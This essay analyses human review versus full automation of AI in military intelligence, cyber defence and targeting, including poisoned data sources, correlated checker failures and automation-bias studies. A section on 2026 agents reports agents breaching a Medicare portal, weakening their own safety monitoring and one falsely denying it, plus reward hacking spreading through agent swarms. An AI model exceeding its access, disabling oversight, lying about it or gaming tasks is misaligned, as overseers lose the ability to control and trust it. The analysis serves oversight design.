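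Abstention is the only design whose errors stay the same on the corrupted day, provided staff working by hand don't use the corrupted source themselves. It also leaves 700 reports unread. On a normal day it is worse than full automation, since the staff make 15 errors in 300 reports and the model makes 20 in 1,000. On the corrupted day, full automation makes 185 more errors than the staff do, so abstention does less harm only if a wrong entry is at least about four times as harmful as a missing one. That is quite plausible for bridges, because a planner with no entry may send someone to look, while a planner with a wrong one may send the convoy. The staff will also try to read the most important reports first, so leaving the other 700 unread does less harm than leaving a random 700 unread.

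The table counts all errors equally, although a closed bridge listed as open can do much more harm than a misspelt village name. A team can use the risk scores from the mapping step to estimate errors separately for high-risk entries, and tolerate a higher count elsewhere.

### Time, wrongful rejections and outages

Reviewing all 1,000 reports takes 33 hours at two minutes each, or 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each. If two minutes is enough for a reviewer to match the cadets' miss rate, reviewers working at that pace catch about 18 errors on a normal day, or one for every 109 minutes of checking. Reviewers who spend 20 seconds per report catch only 8, but they find one every 42 minutes. A manager who measures errors found per hour would therefore prefer the faster review, even though it misses seven times as many errors.

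Whether careful checking is worth the time depends on the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reviewed AI-written briefs about company accounts. The prompt set the time for each look-up at 3 minutes and the loss from each missed error at 10 hours. Under those assumptions, checking every line was worthwhile only when the error rate exceeded 4.5 percent. When the prompt stated the true error rate, the model made about five more look-ups for a tenfold increase in the rate.

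The break-even point applies to anyone who checks drafts, although that experiment is not direct evidence about human reviewers. With the same prices, a headquarters that believed its model was wrong 2 percent of the time would reasonably decide not to check everything. If an attacker then raised the error rate to 20 percent without anyone noticing, the staff would keep checking only as much as made sense at 2 percent.

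Reviewers also reject correct outputs. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses separate rates for accepting wrong advice and accepting correct advice. Both are necessary because a reviewer can reduce the miss rate to zero by rejecting everything, which amounts to abstention but still requires the work of review.

Let *r* be the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, and suppose that staff redo every rejected item by hand, with their usual error rate *h*. The total number of errors under review is then:

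*N* × *q* × *m* + *h* × [*N* × *q* × (1 − *m*) + *N* × (1 − *q*) × *r*]

With the cadets' miss rate and an invented *r* of 10 percent, reviewers on a normal day wrongly reject 98 of the 980 correct entries. Redoing those by hand introduces about 5 new errors, and redoing the 18 wrong entries that the reviewers caught introduces about 1 more. The total is 7.5 errors rather than 1.7, and most of them come from people replacing correct work. This is still far fewer than the 20 errors under full automation, but a reviewer who becomes more suspicious can easily increase the number.

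Good figures for *r* are scarce. Kahn and colleagues coded cadets as rejecting correct advice in about 44 percent of trials, but their measure cannot separate cadets who distrusted the system from those who simply kept their first answer.

Rejections also take time. If the 300 reports a day represent four analysts working ten hours each, at eight minutes a report, careful review takes 33 of their 40 hours. Redoing the 116 rejected entries from scratch takes about 15 more, which brings the total above the hours available. On the corrupted day there are 263 entries to redo, and the total reaches 68 hours. Correcting a draft may be faster than starting again, so these figures are probably too high. Even so, a headquarters that plans for two-minute checks without counting the corrections is likely to end up with hurried ones, and the hurried row of the table would then apply.

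Outages do harm mainly by leaving work undone. If the model is unavailable for a tenth of the day, 100 reports arrive during the outage. A headquarters with no staff for the job leaves all 100 undone, while one that has kept its four analysts can handle 30 and leaves 70. Keeping the staff helps only modestly when the normal volume is more than three times what they can manage, and much depends on whether they pick the right 30 reports.

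### Rates that change with the setting

Whether a 2 percent error rate is pessimistic for a current model depends on what counts as an item. *One note in three (2026)* is a census of notes that deployed AI medical scribes wrote from conversations between clinicians and patients. In a set of mock consultations between real UK clinicians and actors, 43.4 percent of the notes contained at least one verified failure, compared with 28.3 percent in a set of US consultations.

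These are rates per note, and a note contains many statements. If a page contains 30 statements and each has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, about 45 percent of pages contain at least one error. A supplier can still truthfully quote a 2 percent error rate for that system. A headquarters should count errors in the same unit that its reviewers approve.

The miss rate also has two parts, because a reviewer has to notice an error and then correct it properly. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of the US food-assistance programme, models these steps separately. In its main case, the AI flags 80 percent of the errors it could detect in people's casework, and reviewers correct 80 percent of the real errors flagged. Together, the two steps fix 64 percent of the detectable errors, so the miss rate is 36 percent.

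Lowering either the detection rate or the correction rate to 60 percent worsened results by about the same amount. With weaker detection, 17 jurisdictions met their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 met it when they also used ordinary review. With weaker correction, the numbers were 17 and 24. Training analysts to spot errors is therefore of limited use if they lack the information or authority to correct them.

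People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. The students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous images on average when one image in ten was cancerous, and a smaller share when cancerous images were more common.

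The cases reviewers have recently seen affect what they catch. In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, people missed cancerous cells less often when half of the images that came with feedback were cancerous, although only a fifth of the unlabelled images were.

This weakens the table's estimates. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time, so participants had plenty of reason to stay alert. A reviewer who meets one wrong entry in fifty will probably miss far more than 8.3 percent of errors. If the miss rate were 60 percent on a normal day and fell to 18.2 percent once errors became common, the number of errors that took effect would rise from 12 to about 36. The increase would be threefold instead of tenfold, and more of the harm would happen on ordinary days. The direction of this effect is more reliable than its size, because the students examined images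 of cells, which are very different from military reports, and knew how common cancerous cells were in each batch.

Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce errors. When Epping and colleagues combined seven judgements of each image by majority vote, the group missed more of the rare cancerous cells than a typical individual did. A majority vote amplifies whatever most people do, and most judgements of those cells were wrong. Letting any single reviewer stop an item avoids this problem but rejects more correct items.

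In a simulation, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (*Position*, 2025) found that a human-AI team's resistance to attack depended heavily on the person's own accuracy and default level of trust in the model. However, they assumed that an attack on the model could not mislead the person.

### When the reviewer relies on the same corrupted source

That assumption fails if the person checks the model's work against the same source that caused the error. If an attacker plants a false entry in the bridge database, a diligent analyst will open the entry that the summary cites, see that the numbers match and approve the summary. The miss rate for errors of this kind approaches 100 percent, however skilled the analyst is and however long she spends checking.

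If 20 of the 200 errors on the corrupted day are the model's ordinary mistakes and 180 come from the corrupted source, a reviewer as good as the cadets still catches nearly all of the 20. But if the reviewer can check only against that same source, all 180 get through. About 182 errors then take effect, compared with 16.6 in the table, and the miss rate is 91 percent.

Abstention also leads to more errors if the staff use the corrupted database. If the corruption adds the same 18 percentage points to their error rate, they make 69 errors in their 300 reports instead of 15. They still make far fewer errors in total than the reviewed model, but largely because they process fewer reports.

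Rajpurohit and colleagues measured this effect with automated checks. They changed one figure in passages from company filings and put 60 questions about the passages to Mistral-7B. Comparing the answers with the corrupted passages caught 35 percent of the errors, while comparing them with the original passages caught 77 percent. With 40 questions and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model trained to reason step by step, the two checks caught 68 and 90 percent respectively.

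The check against the corrupted passages probably overstates how well the method works. The passage it consulted contained the false figure, so an answer that copied the figure would look correct. The errors it did catch were presumably ones where the model had also misread the passage. The results for the original passages are upper limits, because the researchers always had a correct original and a headquarters may not. The tests also used small models answering questions about finance.

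With Mistral's figures, 130 of the 200 errors on the corrupted day would pass a check against the shared source, and 46 would pass one against an independent source. For the bridge, an independent source might be a call to the engineers who inspected it, or the patrol's original message if the attacker hasn't altered that too.

Asking the model the same question several times doesn't help much either. Mistral's five answers to each question agreed 55 percent of the time when the evidence was clean and 59 percent when it was corrupted, but the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50 percent to zero. With corrupted evidence, the answers agreed because the model was reading the same wrong number each time.

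A shared source can also cause errors without an attacker. Rajpurohit and colleagues' system answered a question about NVIDIA's revenue with sample figures for a different company, AMD. Its automatic validator accepted the answer because every number matched the notes the system had used to write it. The validator did not check whether the notes were about the right company. An analyst who checks a summary only against the reports that the search software found can miss the same kind of error.

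A second AI model used as the reviewer may miss the same errors as the first. If two reviewers each miss 18.2 percent of errors independently, only 3.3 percent get past both. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which deals with AI review of AI-written code, argues that models from the same family share training data and blind spots. The proportion of errors that get past both then rises towards 18.2 percent, so the second check may add very little. People who have the same training and use the same database can also miss the same errors.

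### When errors arrive at the busiest hour

Multiplying the number of wrong outputs by an average miss rate underestimates how many take effect if most of them arrive when reviewers are under pressure. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 reports arrive during calm hours, when reviewers miss 8.3 percent of errors, and 100 arrive in a rush, when they miss 60 percent. The average miss rate is 13.5 percent, which predicts that about 7 of 50 wrong outputs will take effect. That is correct if the 50 are spread evenly across the reports, but 30 take effect if they all arrive in the rush.

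An enemy has good reason to attack the AI system when reviewers are busiest, and may be able to cause that rush by attacking on the ground at the same time. Even without a deliberate plan, heavy fighting brings more reports, more unusual reports and greater reviewer fatigue together. A headquarters should therefore estimate errors for the busiest hour separately, using a miss rate measured under that workload.

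## Full automation and what happens when it fails

A headquarters whose reviewers miss most errors during a rush can slow the work until they catch up, or it can stop requiring their approval. People who favour removing the approval step argue that an enemy sometimes makes slowing down impossible.

### The argument from speed

Supporters of full automation have their best case in cyber defence. When someone publishes a software flaw, attackers race to write an exploit (a program that uses the flaw) and defenders race to install a fix. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief cites the Zero Day Clock, a tracker run by security researchers that measures the mean time between a flaw's publication and the first observed exploit. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025, and below a week and then a day in 2026. The tracker projects one minute by 2028, although a projection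 from so few points deserves little weight.

If an exploit takes a day to appear, an analyst who needs two minutes to approve a fix causes almost no delay. The main delay comes from alerts waiting in a queue. Suppose 500 alerts arrive in an hour and three analysts clear 30 each. After that hour, 410 alerts are still waiting, and the newest will wait about four and a half hours. Automated attackers can easily lengthen the queue, while the defender has to train another analyst to clear it faster.

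Jamming is another argument for full automation. Most drones need a constant radio link to an operator, and enemy interference, terrain or distance can break it. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that such drones are useless once the link is lost, so a force needs machines that can finish a mission alone. This argument is weaker for large language models, because jamming that cuts off the human reviewer will usually also cut off the distant data centre that runs the model. It is stronger for software small enough to run on the weapon, but today that software mostly recognises images.

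The Cipher Brief article also argues that reviewers cannot tell whether a model's reasoning was right without redoing its work, which takes up most of the time the model saved. The author compares such reviewers to Microsoft's "digital escorts", American staff who entered changes to government cloud systems on behalf of more skilled engineers in China, often without understanding the changes. Approval of that kind adds delay and removes few errors. But a reviewer can check part of the work without redoing all of it. For example, an analyst can phone the engineers about one bridge without rereading sixty reports. The author also accepts that reviewers still catch some obvious mistakes.

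The best evidence that AI systems can find and patch software flaws alone comes from the final of the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The rules banned human help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the competing systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real open-source software, and produced accepted patches for 68 percent of those they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws and patched 11 of them. The average cost was about $152 per task, less than any human team would cost. However, a bad patch on a live network can take down the service it was meant to protect, a risk the systems did not face in the contest, where failed patches only lost points.

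The argument therefore supports removing approval from decisions that lose their value within minutes and can be reversed afterwards. The brigade's intelligence summary meets neither condition, because it is due at a fixed hour and a commander may move troops based on it. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has applied the argument much more widely. He announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, saying "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," as The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

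### Which stages the new systems automate

Project Griffin is the US Army's attempt to put the argument into practice on its own networks. In August 2026, the Army called for proposals for agents that read network sensor feeds and automatically carry out defensive actions, according to DefenseScoop. The call drew 108 submissions, and in October the Army was preparing to award two contracts.

Software already handles the early stages. The Army's monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent, according to remarks by Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, reported by The Vanguard USA. Griffin would automate the later stages. In remarks quoted by MeriTalk, Pugh described an "autonomous response within prescribed parameters of a human operator". People would therefore decide in advance which responses an agent may take,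 and the agent would choose among them and act.

In October the Army had not yet decided which responses to allow. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, said that a person still checked all the work of the command's agents, though he expects to loosen the limits step by step. Griffin is therefore a plan for full automation within limits, with no operational record yet.

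Tools for choosing targets stop earlier. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reported on one in June. The policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes step by step how such a system could work. Agents combine intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it, and the software pairs aircraft with munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only aircraft already overhead. The software proposes a bomb with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of harm. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer then weigh the risk that the target escapes against the risk to civilians.

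That arrangement counts as collaboration because people approve the strike. But the software writes the list of choices and the harm estimate that the lawyer relies on. If new options appear every few seconds, approval is the only slow step left, and there will be pressure to shorten it.

In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Operators directed it to the station, and its onboard software then chose the specific object to hit, probably propane tanks, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026). The software appears to have been image recognition, so the case concerns automation in general and is not evidence about language models.

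| Stage | Project Griffin, as planned | Target-options system | Drone in Zaporizhzhia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring | Software reads network sensors | Software gathers intercepts, images and posts | Drone's own sensors |
| Analysing | Software flags malicious activity | Software ranks targets and estimates harm | Software recognises objects |
| Choosing | Agent, within limits set by operators | Software proposes, people decide | People chose the place, software chose the object |
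| Acting | Agent | People order the strike | Drone |

CSIS states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and that Russia's V2U drone has come closest. It later states in the same paper that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The two statements cannot both be true under the same definition of autonomy, which shows some of the uncertainty in the public record.

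### Wrong outputs with nobody to stop them

When every wrong output takes effect, the kind of error matters as well as the number, as Griffin illustrates. Pugh's 90 percent figure covers attacks that the platform catches, but a system that acts also needs a very low rate of false alarms. Suppose a network produces a million events a day, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a 90 percent success rate finds 90 of them. If it also flags one harmless event in a thousand, it flags about 1,000 harmless events, and about eleven of every twelve automatic responses affect legitimate traffic.

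When an AI agent responds to suspected intrusions without human approval, a false alarm may disconnect a supply clerk or a radar feed instead of just wasting an analyst's time. Blocking a network address for ten minutes is tolerable, but shutting down a logistics server during an offensive may do more harm than the intrusion. An enemy who learns how the detector works can also make a friendly machine look hostile so that the defender's agent disconnects it.

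Failure does more harm when many units use copies of the same model, because the copies can all fail together. If 50 brigades read the same ambiguous report and each staff, working alone, has a 5 percent chance of misreading it, an average of two or three will get it wrong. If they all use a model that misreads such reports 2 percent of the time, the average falls to one, but all 50 are wrong together in one case out of 50 and right in the rest. When they are all wrong, no neighbouring headquarters can contradict them. This is the extreme case, because real copies would read different documents and so differ somewhat. An attacker who finds wording that fools the model in one brigade would still expect it to work in the others.

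A second program that checks the first helps less when both tend to miss the same errors, and Ghanem gives a formula for the difference. Let *b*(*x*) be the chance that the first program makes an error in situation *x*, and *t*(*x*) the chance that the checker misses it. The share of cases in which an error gets past both is:

E[*b*] × E[*t*] + Cov(*b*, *t*)

The first term is the average error rate times the average miss rate. The second, the covariance, is positive when both programs tend to fail in the same situations.

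Suppose the first program errs in 10 percent of cases and the checker misses 20 percent. If their failures are unrelated, an error gets through in 2 percent of cases. But suppose one situation in ten is hard. In hard situations the first program errs 55 percent of the time and the checker misses 65 percent, while in easy ones they err and miss 5 and 15 percent of the time. The averages across all situations are still 10 and 20 percent, but errors now get through in 4.25 percent of cases, more than twice as many. These numbers are invented, but a team can find its own by planting known errors and comparing how often the checker misses them with how often it misses the first program's real errors.

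A checker bought from another company may still tend to fail on the same problems as the model it checks, because rival models learn from much of the same public text. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured this effect across programs that write, defend and test the same software, although studies of pairs of models suggest it exists. Ordinary analysis software and mathematical proofs fail in different ways from a language model, so they are better checkers for the errors they cover.

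### Supervisors who lose track

Many designs leave a person on the loop to take over when the automation fails. Researchers have studied this arrangement for decades. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. A higher degree meant the machine took over later stages of the task, or did more within a stage.

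More automation improved performance while the machine worked, and it tended to reduce the operators' workload. When the machine failed, operators who had relied on more automation did worse and knew less about what was going on. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The harm was most likely once automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action.

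Whether more automation is worthwhile depends on how often the machine fails. If automation adds 5 points to routine performance and subtracts 40 when it fails, it improves average performance as long as failures occur less than about 11 percent of the time. An engineer can estimate that frequency for a factory, but in a war the enemy influences it and wants failures to happen when they do the most damage.

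Jamieson and Skraaning disputed how far the pattern applies outside the laboratory. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they did not find the expected trade-off among trained operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear plant's control room. This is a serious objection because much of the earlier work used simpler tasks, and a military operations room is more like a control room than a student experiment.

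Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the study lacked a measure of routine performance, used an unsuitable kind of automation and may have had too few participants to detect the effect. They added that the operators' own ratings partly supported the effect. These criticisms are fair, because a small study can easily miss a real effect, but they don't show that the effect occurs among experts. The critics also asked for more research in such settings.

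On balance, military planners can reasonably assume this effect by default, though its size among trained crews is still uncertain. None of these experiments involved generative AI. A language model may make things worse for the person taking over because it rarely signals that it has failed, whereas operators in many of the experiments knew they had to take over.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Its radar and software track objects in the air, classify them and recommend or launch interceptors. Ballistic missiles leave a crew very little time to respond, so the designers automated most of the sequence.

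On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's identification signal had probably failed, and the battery lacked the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture of the airspace. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had focused much more on recognising generic threats than on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

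On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Software had wrongly reported a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it launched.

People had to approve the Tornado engagement, but nobody approved the launch against the F/A-18. In both cases, the Patriot crews depended on the same software for nearly everything they knew about the target. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's record in 2005 and found that the operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended more operator oversight and control.

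The board also explained how a seemingly good system could do this. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, so the radars had perhaps millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even a tiny error rate will produce a few disasters at that volume. The three deaths must also be weighed against the people the interceptors protected, and a crew that approved every shot slowly would have been little use against a real missile. The Tornado crew died in a case that did not require speed, but nothing on the operators' screen made that clear.

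### Agents in 2026

Patriot could only track objects and fire at them, but an agent built on a language model can do whatever its software tools and permissions allow, including things its designers did not foresee. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026, most of them from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

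In June one of OpenAI's agents broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor. In two other cases, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that OpenAI thought the agents might have been overly persistent in a harmless way, but had no satisfying explanation.

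The company published nineteen cases but not the total number of tasks, so the failure rate cannot be calculated, and the cases include only what it noticed and chose to publish. They do show that such failures occur outside the laboratory, at a developer with far more expertise in these models than most armies have. The monitoring cases matter most for a design with a human on the loop. A supervisor can stop an agent only after seeing what it does, so an agent that can alter its own monitoring can remove the only safeguard left in such a design.

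Eubank said in October that none of Army Cyber Command's agents had strayed. This is mildly reassuring, but those agents worked first in a test environment and then under human checks, with narrow permissions. Their record is little evidence of how they would behave without the checks.

AI agents working in groups can also copy one another's reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task through a loophole without doing the work as intended. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent copying, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with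 a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

A team that tests one agent alone may therefore badly underestimate how often agents in a group will cheat. At a 2 percent rate, and with no influence between agents, about five of 256 would cheat. Once cheating spreads, the total depends on which agents can see one another's work. The result about rejected cheats also means that supervisors who catch the first cheat cannot assume that the agents that saw its method are safe. The experiments did not use military tasks, and network defence may offer fewer loopholes. But an agent told to close alerts could close them without investigating, and a dashboard that counts closed alerts would not reveal this.

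### What the rules allow

US policy does not forbid full automation, even for weapons. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further human input. Such weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also review most of them.

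The 2012 version of the directive did not use the phrase "human in the loop" or ban autonomous weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The 2023 rewrite kept that approach and an exemption for cyber capabilities, so the directive does not govern Griffin. It also exempts from senior review some supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. This second exemption rests on the argument from speed, and Patriot is the type of system it is meant for.

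The word "appropriate" sets no minimum time for a decision and does not specify what the operator must know. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the risks. Allies use similarly flexible wording. The United Kingdom asks for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted in The Cove, an Australian Army publication. A flexible standard can sensibly cover both a missile interceptor and a sniper drone, but it gives an inspector little to measure.

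On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. One aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to Senator Ruben Gallego's office. A week later Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would protect troops and allies if a revision shortened testing or reduced human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but no revised text appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 version is still current. A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would write the human-judgment requirement into law, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains.

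The directive also leaves out decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that it covers weapons but not software that analyses intelligence, generates targets or ranks courses of action. They want it to require a named accountable person for each engagement and careful human review of every target the software produces. CSIS instead proposes extending the definition of an autonomous weapon to any software that can select and engage targets without an operator. That would cover a command system able to order strikes by itself, but not a tool that drafts a target list for a person to approve, which is how the Pentagon's published uses of language models in targeting work.

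Policies also have little effect unless people follow them. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Three of the ten officials it surveyed did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. But without monitoring, a fully automated system can go on failing until someone outside notices the damage. Suppliers may set stricter limits than the government, as Anthropic did when it refused to supply its models for fully autonomous weapons.

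No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, although the existing laws of war apply to them. States have discussed one for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts mines and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate", Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported.

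Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban. The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block it, and Russia held up the formal sessions from the start by refusing to adopt the agenda. The United States, Israel, Belarus and Britain also had reservations about a binding treaty, according to cash.ch's *Regeln für Killerroboter*. Brazil's ambassador remarked there that some countries hide behind Russia.

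Russia has long argued in its papers to the expert group that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. China's position is harder to classify. Its 2018 paper to the group listed five characteristics of the weapons at issue, including no human control at any point in the task, no way to stop the weapon once it starts, and an ability to learn beyond what people expect. Hardly any army would want a weapon with all five, so a ban based on that definition would leave nearly every practical system legal, including a drone that picks its own target but can be switched off.

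The United States and China have also reached an informal understanding. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that people must take part in military decisions involving AI, and that advanced systems should not decide on major operations independently. He provided no written text, definition of a major operation or means of verification, according to Sky News Arabia's *تفاهم أميركي صيني.. هل يمنع الآلة من اتخاذ قرار القتل؟*. An officer who approves a machine's list without time to check it would satisfy the understanding as Bessent described it.

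## How well human reviewers catch the machine's errors

Human review helps only if the reviewer notices when the machine is wrong. Automation bias means accepting a machine's wrong advice (an error of commission) or failing to act because the machine gave no warning (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion means rejecting correct advice. The brigade analyst commits an error of commission if she signs off a draft that lists the unsafe bridge as open. She commits an error of omission if the draft leaves the bridge out and she never asks about it. She shows algorithm aversion if she strikes out a correct warning because she has stopped trusting the tool.

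Until recently, people had very little data when they argued about which failure to expect. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume officers will rubber-stamp a machine's targets. He warns that this assumption risks becoming conventional wisdom before anyone knows whether it is true. Several teams have now tested it, mostly on tasks much simpler than checking a page against sixty reports.

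### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and used the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they did ten rounds with a limit of 7 or 10 seconds and some of the features partly or fully hidden.

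In most rounds, participants gave an answer and then received a recommendation, which they could follow or ignore. The text attributed it to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing. Recommendations were randomly right or wrong. In the remaining rounds, participants got no recommendation and were told that their team could not reach them.

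People with the least AI knowledge, familiarity and experience were slightly averse to relying on the machine. Those with a little more were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate how much they know. The survey included few real experts, since only 25 of the 9,000 respondents answered both of its factual questions about AI correctly. But the pattern should worry a force that gained a million chatbot users in two months, because many of them may know just enough about AI to be most prone to this bias.

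### What the cadet study counts

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to West Point cadets in May 2025. Of the 529 cadets they invited, 236 took part, in return for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main results use only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

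Cadets switched to a wrong AI recommendation 20 times, and members of the public did so 143 times. The paper reports this as 3.9 percent of 516 rounds for cadets and 9.0 percent of 1,592 rounds for the public. Those totals seem to include every easy round with AI advice, and in about half of them the advice was right, so following it could not have caused an error. The paper also gives rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public, which cover only rounds with wrong advice and adjust for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. These rates better measure how often people follow a machine's mistake.

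Even the 8.3 percent rate understates how often cadets missed the machine's errors, because it counts only cadets who changed their answer to match the machine. It leaves out those who had already misidentified the aircraft and then saw the AI make the same mistake. Cadets were right in 77 percent of the practice rounds. If they did equally well in the timed rounds, about 23 percent of wrong recommendations agreed with a mistake the cadet had already made, and around 30 percent of all wrong recommendations became the cadet's final answer. The public was right in 52 percent of practice rounds, barely better than chance, and the same calculation gives well over half for them. An error estimate that uses the published rates therefore overstates how well human review catches errors.

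The paper's figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4 percent for cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, have a similar problem in the other direction. Each round had two possible answers and the advice was right or wrong at random, so it should have contradicted a participant's first answer about half the time, regardless of skill. The design implies that cadets received AI advice in roughly 524 easy rounds and that the advice should have contradicted them in about 260. The paper reports filtering for contradictory advice, but its total of 516 is close to the unfiltered number. The 229 "rejections" therefore probably include many rounds in which the cadet was already right, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer. The paper's conclusion that aversion was much more common than automation bias deserves little weight.

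The gap between cadets and the public looks solid, but its cause is uncertain. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and education about AI taught the cadets when to trust a machine, but say they cannot prove it. Other differences could also explain the gap, since the cadets were volunteers, took the test three years after the public did, and were better at the task. When the researchers analyzed everyone together, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which weakens the explanation from education.

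The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the source was described as extensively tested, but whether it was human or AI made little difference. The researchers interpreted this as well-calibrated trust. Trusting a tested system more is sensible when the label is accurate, but here the label carried no information, because the advice was right or wrong at random under either label. Every system that a headquarters fields will come with an assurance that it was tested, including one that an enemy poisoned after the testing.

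Participants also committed to an answer before they saw any advice, whereas the brigade analyst normally reads the model's draft first and has no answer of her own to defend. The advice was a one-line verdict attributed to an "AI algorithm", with no chatbot involved. The experiment did not measure errors of omission.

### Military personnel who discount the machine

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross came much closer to real targeting in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They rebuilt the interface of a real military decision-support system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed this gap. Shereshevsky reports no evidence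 of automation bias. According to the study's abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations promoted "more thoughtful evaluations" of the machine's recommendations.

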